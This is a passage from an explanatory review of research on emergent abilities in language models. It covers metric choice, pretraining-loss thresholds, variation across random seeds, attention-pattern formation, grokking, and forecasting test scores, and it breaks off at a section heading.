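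Hu and colleagues accept the argument about small tests but not the one about metrics. They object that a smoother metric doesn't explain why exact match, the metric evaluators care about, rises suddenly. The formula for $p^L$ does offer an explanation, so they examined what compounding can produce. Suppose an answer takes several steps and the loss on each step follows its own power law. As models grow, the loss on the fastest-improving steps becomes negligible and the loss on the slowest-improving step dominates. Progress on the whole answer then slows relative to a single power law.

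But on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require models to pick up deliberately unnatural patterns from the prompt, the improvement in success rates accelerated instead. (On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.) Compounding steps that each follow a power law can't produce this acceleration. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may switch to a better internal method for the task, but they had only 20 questions per task and describe their check of this idea as superficial.

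### Smooth afterwards is not the same as predictable

Wei answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it helped predict when exact match will rise, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. In his own group's results, loss had improved while accuracy stayed flat, but the loss curves did not show where accuracy would start to rise. He also doubted that testing more model sizes would change much, because even if the accuracy curve proved smooth, nobody could predict the rise from its flat part.

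That last point is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues' sampling shows that some of the lines that look flat aren't. The rest of the reply stands. Every language model tested in the 2023 paper already existed. The paper recommends continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, and advises anyone who prefers exact match to use a large test, but it doesn't forecast a larger model's score. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article for the general public, and said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Rescoring the outputs of existing models doesn't justify that much confidence.

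### Which errors matter in use?

Partial credit helps track progress, but partly right answers may be worthless. Wei's example is 15 + 23. The answer 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but a user wants 38, and any rule for rewarding 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance doesn't measure how close two numbers are. Berti and colleagues consider the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is one edit away from the right answer but off by 7,000. If the right answer is 10000 and each digit is a token, 9999 is five edits away but off by only 1.

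Edit distance can also miss partial progress within a single digit. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models about 17,000 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. The model's output apparently reflected some information about the correct digit, but edit distance would score it the same as any other wrong digit. Other model families didn't show this pattern. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average, which is close enough for a rough estimate but not for uses that need an exact answer, such as a bank balance.

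Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. Some tasks have a built-in threshold. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether models can follow long official manuals, for instance to work out the offence level that federal sentencing rules assign to a crime. Its main metric is exact match, because each case has a single correct result. It also reports how many levels off the answers are, to measure partial progress. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes a compromise, which is to score a model by its highest loss on any token of the right answer. This score changes gradually, but a model does well on it only by predicting every token of the answer well.

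In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle because every step in a series must succeed, and that people often can't break a task down into those steps before they have solved it.

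Sinha and colleagues calculate how much this can matter for long tasks. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the length of task that it completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If every step must be right and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points. But the success rate on a 300-step job would rise from 5% to 74%, and a smoother metric wouldn't make the 99% model any more useful for that job.

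## Do any jumps remain when the metric is continuous?

On some tests, sudden rises remain even when the metric changes gradually with the model's probabilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers that plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, and another that trained the same small networks hundreds of times with different random seeds.

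### Pretraining loss in place of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained 31 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The 12 test datasets, half of them Chinese, ranged from trivia questions to math word problems.

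When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve. On most tasks, scores from the three long runs followed different curves when plotted against training compute.

Loss combines the effects of model size and training text. In the formula that Hoffmann's group fitted, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 660 billion tokens, and one with 32 billion parameters after about 56 billion. If loss determines ability, the two should score the same at that point, although the larger one has used nearly twice the compute. (Du's group used different text, so these token counts don't carry over to their models.)

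On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues therefore redefine emergence: an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower pretraining loss. If chance performance counts as zero, the score at loss $L$ is

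$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. With the amount of training text fixed, loss follows a scaling law in the number of parameters $N$,

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

so the ability appears once $N$ exceeds $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. The size thresholds of 2022 then follow from a threshold in loss. More training text lowers $L_\infty$ and moves the size threshold down, which may be part of the reason that LLaMA did well on MMLU at sizes where earlier models had failed.

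The value 2.2 applies only to this set of models. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, so Du and colleagues claim the relation only for a fixed training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Of these, the corpus matters most. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), changing the pretraining data changed how pretraining loss related to loss on test data, while most of the other training choices tested barely affected it. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports a different relation between training loss and test error for each pretraining dataset. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models with the same architecture and validation loss but different training data could score differently on the same task. A developer who changes the data mixture partway through a project can therefore no longer use the old loss threshold.

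Even among models trained on the same data, the evidence for a common threshold is weak. None of the 28 smaller models rose clearly above chance on the four tests, so the evidence comes from three training runs, one at each size. Du's group also checked LLaMA and another open family, Pythia. Each family's scores mostly followed one curve on easier tasks, but neither family could be used to test the threshold. The largest Pythia model stays at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta didn't release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

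A small experiment by Daniels and colleagues gives some independent support. They trained small Transformers on interrupted number sequences and found that larger models learned each ability after fewer training examples but at about the same loss as smaller ones. Models of every size began to continue a resumed sequence at a loss slightly above 0.1, and to resume one from its label at about 0.065. In one set of runs, however, the smallest model learned to resume sequences at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

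### A bend is not a jump

To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the three long runs on MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option and, separately, the Brier score. Both scores still changed direction at a loss of about 2.2. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, and its answers come after several written steps. Errors compounding over many tokens could produce a flat start there, so the GSM8K results aren't evidence against the metric explanation.

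The Brier score also improved before the loss reached the threshold, which looks like the gradual progress Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the Brier score, like the loss, can improve just because a model becomes less confident in its mistakes. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with complete confidence is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is $\tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.5$. If it instead gives every option a probability of 0.25, its score improves to $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. This makes it better calibrated but no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models achieved such scores only after their loss fell past the threshold.

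A Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove ignorance, since an overconfident model that is right 30% of the time could also score that high. Here accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance, so the conclusion is reasonable. Du and colleagues extend the argument to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer's group had made jumps disappear with the Brier score. They think only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks. This depends on their assumption that Schaeffer's group had divided each score by the number of options, which they inferred from a value that otherwise seemed too low.

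Under the continuous metrics, the performance curves still bend, but they don't jump. The new definition does not require a jump at $\eta$, because $f$ can start at zero and rise from there. Du and colleagues describe the scores as climbing gradually. Their results therefore give more support to the claim that abilities are hard to predict than to the claim that they appear suddenly. Anyone who had only the checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 would have wrongly predicted that MMLU scores would stay flat.

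Even the sharpness of the bend is uncertain. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A curve that rose very slowly at first would look flat until the gain exceeded that margin.

### Learning to answer with a letter

A continuous metric doesn't measure what a model knows if the model can't yet use lettered options. With four options, the correct letter then gets a probability of about 0.25 on average, whatever the model knows, and the Brier score is calculated from the same letter probabilities.

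A jump can remain when the metric is continuous. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, each on 210 billion tokens. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter. They averaged 37.5% when the evaluators instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, and that score had risen steadily throughout training. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its score with letters jumped at about 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a continuous metric, and from then on exceeded its score with answer texts.

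A simpler test isolates the skill of answering with the right letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave models questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered colours to choose from. The question contains the answer, so the only difficulty is giving the right letter. OLMo 7B's accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that had just learned this skill still did poorly on harder tests such as MMLU. A skill like this, needed for every question, could make a whole MMLU score jump.

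*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. When the models were scored on answer letters in MMLU, the sharp rise between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations of training compute remained under the Brier score, which is continuous. When they were scored on the text of the answers instead, even ordinary accuracy rose much more smoothly. In this comparison, the answer format mattered more than whether the metric was continuous.

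They then fine-tuned the models from before November 2023 on questions from other multiple-choice tests. After 64,000 examples, the point at which MMLU scores began to rise had moved from about $10^{22}$ operations, the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, to $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of a 410-million-parameter one. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. The full set of about 100,000 examples contained only 30 million tokens, too few to teach much of MMLU's subject matter, so the examples probably helped mostly by making the task familiar.

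This evidence suggests a broader version of the metric explanation, in which the test's format can hide gradual gains in knowledge even when the metric is continuous. But some abrupt change remains, because OLMo and the 13-billion-parameter model both learned to use letters within a fairly short stretch of training. This modest skill may be what appears suddenly, while knowledge of the 57 subjects grows slowly.

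Format is unlikely to explain everything that Du's group found. RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, has a similar multiple-choice prompt, yet its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier, since each question comes with an article that contains the information needed to answer it. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, although its scores also began to rise earlier when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems. If format delayed the rise on the exams and exact match delayed it on GSM8K, it would be a coincidence that both rises began at a loss of about 2.2. The coincidence might be a small one, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training. By Hoffmann's formula, a 32-billion-parameter model needs nearly three times as much text to reach a loss of 2.1 as to reach 2.2.

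### One size, two outcomes

Graphs of emergence usually show one training run per model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard trained 200 small Transformers at each size, differing only in the random seed. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each sum in reverse order and had markers showing which digits belonged together, which makes it possible to generalise to longer numbers.

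At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successes and the accuracy of the successful runs both increased, mostly gradually. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that a failed run scores 2% and a successful run 90%.

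| Parameters | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 6.4 | 2 |
| 2 million | 20% | 19.6 | 2 |
| 4 million | 40% | 37.2 | 2 |
| 8 million | 60% | 54.8 | 90 |
| 16 million | 80% | 72.4 | 90 |
| 32 million | 95% | 85.6 | 90 |

The last column shows the most likely result at each size. It jumps from 2 to 90 between 4 and 8 million parameters, although the chance of success rises only from 40% to 60%. Researchers who train one network at each size have about a 55% chance of getting a single clean step somewhere in the table. In most other cases, the curve would rise and fall. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the initial weights it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a larger one.

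In the example, the single-run curve would still jump under a finer metric if failed and successful runs also differed widely on that metric. Zhao and colleagues checked this by scoring each network on its highest loss for any token of the right answer, and still found two clusters. They used the highest loss because errors are rare, and an average over a long answer would hide them. A defender of the metric explanation could reply that the gap between the clusters might be much smaller in the average loss.

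These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Many of the jumps reflect a gradual change in the probability of learning the skill, although individual runs still succeed or fail. One change stayed abrupt even with more runs. Highly accurate networks first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. This looks like a minimum capacity for the task, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

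Random variation can make performance seem to get worse with size. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks of each size for a second task, which was to continue a count beyond the lengths used in training. Average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

### From small networks to language models

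Training 80 language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao's group instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and did 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% (chance) or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored at about chance or better.

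The split at 10% also appeared in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution with $p < 0.001$. Training loss had one smooth peak, so even with the data and architecture fixed, runs with similar training losses could end up in different groups. Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't split at 10%, but it did at lower proportions of MMLU questions.

A score near 0% is far below the 25% expected by chance, so the lower group had failed to relearn the answer format. Most of the difference between the groups therefore again comes from whether the runs answer with a letter, and only the runs clearly above 25% had also recovered some knowledge.

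The experiment is good evidence that a continuous metric can leave two separate groups, but weaker evidence about full pretraining. All 80 runs started with most of the weights of one model that had already learned to answer such questions, so training only had to repair the damage. In ordinary pretraining, the random seed affects every layer from the start, which could make the outcomes vary more, or the much larger amount of training could make them vary less.

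Larger runs from scratch don't settle the question. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained had similar scores on most benchmarks. On MMLU with letter answers, the standard deviation was about half a point, which rules out a wide split, but all ten models were still at chance, so they wouldn't be expected to diverge yet. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tasks. Three runs are few, and an average can hide a split on a single task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides the clearest support from complete pretraining runs. It reports sudden, seed-dependent learning in Pythia models, but these had at most 410 million parameters.

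Large models' performance can also fluctuate within a single training run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B on prompts in which an obvious pattern suggests a wrong answer. In one, the worked examples are arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4 instead of the correct answer, 8. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while the pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable.

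The swings remained when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the difference in probability between the right answer and the tempting one, so accuracy alone hadn't created them. Probabilities can still exaggerate a small internal change when two answers are nearly tied. If the natural logarithm of the odds for the right answer goes from +2 to −2, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The prompts are designed to produce near ties, which ordinary questions rarely do, and this may be why the standard benchmarks stayed level. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. On tests of this kind, one checkpoint can therefore be as misleading as one random seed, even for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens.

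## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Researchers can follow how an ability develops in a single model if its developers saved checkpoints during training. Graphs of emergence can't show this because they compare finished models of different sizes. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of training. In small models, an ability often appears at the same time as certain attention heads change where they take information from.

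### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

An attention head's weighted average at position $i$ depends on a score $s_{ij}$ for each token $j$ up to that position. The head converts these scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

An attention head's weights at each position add up to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern. An untrained head spreads its weight roughly evenly across tokens. A head with a sparse pattern puts nearly all of it on a few tokens, such as the previous token.

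Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University tracked these patterns in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

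The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous metric, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't create the jump. In the same interval, some attention heads went from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns. One began attending to the previous token and another to the token that had to be copied, much like the two parts of the induction mechanism. The same thing happened on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

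To test whether the attention patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues ran a prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each head's attention weights. They then ran the prompt through the checkpoint just before the jump, replacing the weights of each head in turn with the recorded ones. They selected the 16 heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing the weights of all 16 at once gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, so it could evidently use the right information once attention supplied it.

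This shows what was missing on one prompt, but not that the earlier checkpoint had a general ability it couldn't express. The recorded patterns came from the same prompt, so they pointed to the useful tokens in it. In the 410-million-parameter models, the 16 most important heads for one copying prompt and the 16 for another had six in common on average, which is well above chance, but only two in one seed. Models also solved different prompts of the same task at different points in training, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than these curves. Even a jump on a single prompt may have taken a while, since 1,000 steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens.

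### Why sparse patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani's group also built tasks with a known one. In the first, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, meaning 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. The three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay fixed throughout training, and the model has to discover them. Its loss stayed level for long stretches and fell in a step each time it learned the positions for another output bit.

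Parity is hard to learn because a nearly right guess is no better than a wrong one. Suppose the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 9, and the model uses 2, 5 and 11. It will be right only when bits 9 and 11 are equal, which happens half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that a method that relies on correlations with the answer needs on the order of $n^k$ tests to find $k$ relevant bits among $n$, although about $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify them. In their experiments, the training time of small networks grew at roughly this rate, and error stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. None of a million runs finished much sooner than usual, as some would have if the networks had been guessing until they got lucky. Instead, training gradually strengthened the right solution while loss and accuracy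 barely changed.

The number of possible sets of positions roughly indicates which versions a Transformer could learn. The table lists these counts alongside the results Baherwani and colleagues report for runs of 10,000 steps.

| Input bits | Relevant bits per output | Possible sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
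| 32 | 16 | About 600 million | Not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant positions made the models learn smoothly and almost at once, even when 8 of the 16 bits were relevant. The difficulty was in finding those positions rather than computing the parity.

Long contexts slow learning even when the pattern is simple. In the second task, each cell in a row changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows meant longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for the right positions, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length. Long rows probably slow learning partly because a head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/n$, so the relevant ones hardly affect its output when $n$ is large. To put 90% of its weight on one token,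 a head has to score that token 4.4 points above the rest if there are 10 tokens, and 9.1 points above if there are 1,000.

More heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This may also be why larger Pythia models learned sooner, though they have wider vectors and often more layers too. The comparison with language is loose because the relevant positions are fixed in these tasks, but in a sentence they depend on the words.

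### Grammar in BERT

Masked models show a similar sequence on a broader ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, retrained BERT with three random seeds and tracked how it learned grammar. Trained BERT models have attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In all three runs, these heads formed abruptly during a steep fall in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, the models began to do much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics.

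Chen and colleagues then trained BERT with a penalty for attending to grammatical neighbours. The heads didn't form, and the later improvement in grammar didn't happen. This is stronger evidence than the timing, but the penalty blocks some of the most useful connections in a sentence, so it may do other damage. Across random seeds, models whose attention matched the grammar more closely weren't reliably better at the grammar test.

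Rewarding this grammatical attention structure throughout training helped the model early on but hurt it later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps made the model somewhat better at step 100,000, though the advantage was no longer significant with longer training. Early suppression probably helped because grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner when grammatical attention is unavailable.

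### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

BERT's drop was large enough to see in the total loss. Most gains are too small to see there, and the theory of discrete skills implies that many of them together could produce a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these small gains without choosing in advance which skills to test.

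An obvious approach is to group examples whose losses fall at the same time. But one example may need several skills, and its loss mixes their effects. The method that Kangaslahti and colleagues developed, POLCA, therefore also splits up the change in the weights. It has three steps:

1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. Discard those along which the average loss doesn't fall over training.
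2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, calculate how much of the change in loss came from movement along $b$. To a first approximation, between checkpoints $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, this is $\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$: the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. POLCA adds a correction for curvature.
3. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have a similar shape.

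One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, where some output digits require carrying a 1. Grouping the digits by ordinary loss produced no group in which more than 51% involved a carry, while POLCA's purest group reached 97%. About a third of POLCA's groups showed a sudden gain after the average loss had levelled off, and none of the ordinary groups did. POLCA makes a separate set of groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure one, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

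In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the final labels by looking at the examples. A sudden gain along one direction also may not show in the model's behavior, because movement in other directions can offset it or spread it out. POLCA is therefore better at finding candidate skills than at showing that each one appears suddenly in use. It also needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations, which take so much computing that nobody knows what it would find in a large model.

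### Gradual parts, sudden results

A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when the parts of the mechanism behind it develop smoothly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer Transformer to label an image by finding the matching one earlier in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed. By holding selected activations fixed throughout training, the researchers separated the mechanism into three interacting parts, each of which developed smoothly.

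If the mechanism's performance is the product of how well its three parts work, it can rise steeply for the same reason that exact-match scores do. But this multiplication happens inside the network and can affect the loss itself, so a smoother metric wouldn't remove the jump.

Some important attention heads develop slowly, without an obvious jump. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. The heads that carry a compact representation of the task, which matter more for learning from examples, began to strengthen only at about step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Accuracy with examples in the prompt started to improve when the induction heads appeared and then rose gradually.

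Performance can get worse before an ability appears. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used prompts like the one about Mary and John to measure how often Pythia gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. The 160-million-parameter model fell from about 50% to 32% by step 2,000, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. It later got almost every prompt right. Early in training, a group of heads copied the repeated name into the prediction, and the head that would later suppress it had barely developed. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, putting the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement.

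The heads behind an ability can also change after it has appeared. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token and found induction heads in each within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Only about a third of the heads that qualified as induction heads either then or at the end of training qualified at both times.

### Grokking

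All these sudden gains occur while a model is still learning to fit its training data. In grokking, a network fits the training data early but generalises to new examples only after much more training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it took around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

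They worked out the method it had learned. The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes five values. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, and for other answers they partly cancel.

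Because they knew the method the network used, Nanda and colleagues could remove everything else from its output and measure how well the method worked alone. Its performance improved steadily while the network's accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Grokking is therefore another case in which a gradual change inside the network produces a sudden change in its behaviour.

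Grokking experiments are a poor model of ordinary pretraining, where a network sees most text only once or a few times and has less opportunity to memorise it before generalising. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models trained on nearly fresh data, though it occurs at different times for different groups of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

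### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Some abilities might be impossible below a certain size, however long training lasts. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) considers questions that require following a chain, such as "x = 7. y = x. z = y. z = ?" Each attention layer can at most triple the number of links collected at a position, so a chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. For example, two layers aren't enough for five steps, since $\log_3 10$ is about 2.1. The proof assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information. Muşat calls this result a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage.

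It shows that a real threshold can exist, whatever the metric. But this threshold is far too low to explain the jumps reported in 2022. By the formula, the 16 layers of Pythia-1B would be enough for chains of 21 million steps. Training was the greater obstacle in Muşat's experiments. Models with up to eight layers failed even on three-step chains when they were trained only on the final answer. When training also rewarded the intermediate links, the models learned the links in order. In a 24-layer model, the necessary heads appeared one after another, starting with an induction head.

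Other studies also find that depth helps, but without such a clean cutoff. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), one extra layer roughly doubled the number of steps that small Transformers could learn, though some models had partial success with fewer layers than the theory seemed to require. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the product of layers, width, heads and numerical precision, so a wider model may need fewer layers. These limits apply when a model answers immediately. If it writes out the intermediate steps, it runs through all its layers again for each new token, so a shallow model can follow a longer chain.

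## Can an ability be forecast before the model is trained?

Developers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss quite accurately by training much smaller models, but its score on a test is harder to forecast. The loss is an average over millions of tokens and falls steadily even in small models, so developers can extrapolate the trend. A test score comes from a few hundred or a few thousand answers, and the small models may all score at chance, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

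Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast of a 25-billion-parameter model's final loss in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and needed 300 times less compute than the training run. For comparison, the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was about 3%. Smaller models in the same series, trained with less than about $10^{21}$ operations, scored near chance on the benchmarks, even as the probabilities behind their answers improved smoothly.

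Loss forecasts can also go wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on larger models. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The stated margins of error may also be too narrow. In a simulation reported in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 61% of the time at scales beyond those used for the fit.

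### From probability to accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the point at which predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

$$\ln p_{\text{correct}} \;\rightarrow\; p_{\text{correct}} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_j p_j} \;\rightarrow\; \text{right or wrong},$$

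where the sum covers all the options. At each step they calculated how closely the score for that question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step made no difference to the rank correlation, because it preserves the order of the scores. At the third step, where the wrong options enter, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

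In a made-up question with two options, a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of a tempting wrong one from 0.01 to 0.05. The log-probability of the correct option improves from −3.91 to −3.22, but its share of the two options' total falls from 0.67 to 0.44, so the answer changes from right to wrong. The Brier score also worsens, from 0.22 to 0.62, because it is calculated from the same shares. In the real data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

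This qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, by some of the same researchers, that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous and followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but using it didn't recover the predictability lost when the wrong options were included in the calculation. The log-probability of the correct answer is much more predictable, but it doesn't determine whether the model will choose that answer.

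### Forecasting in two steps

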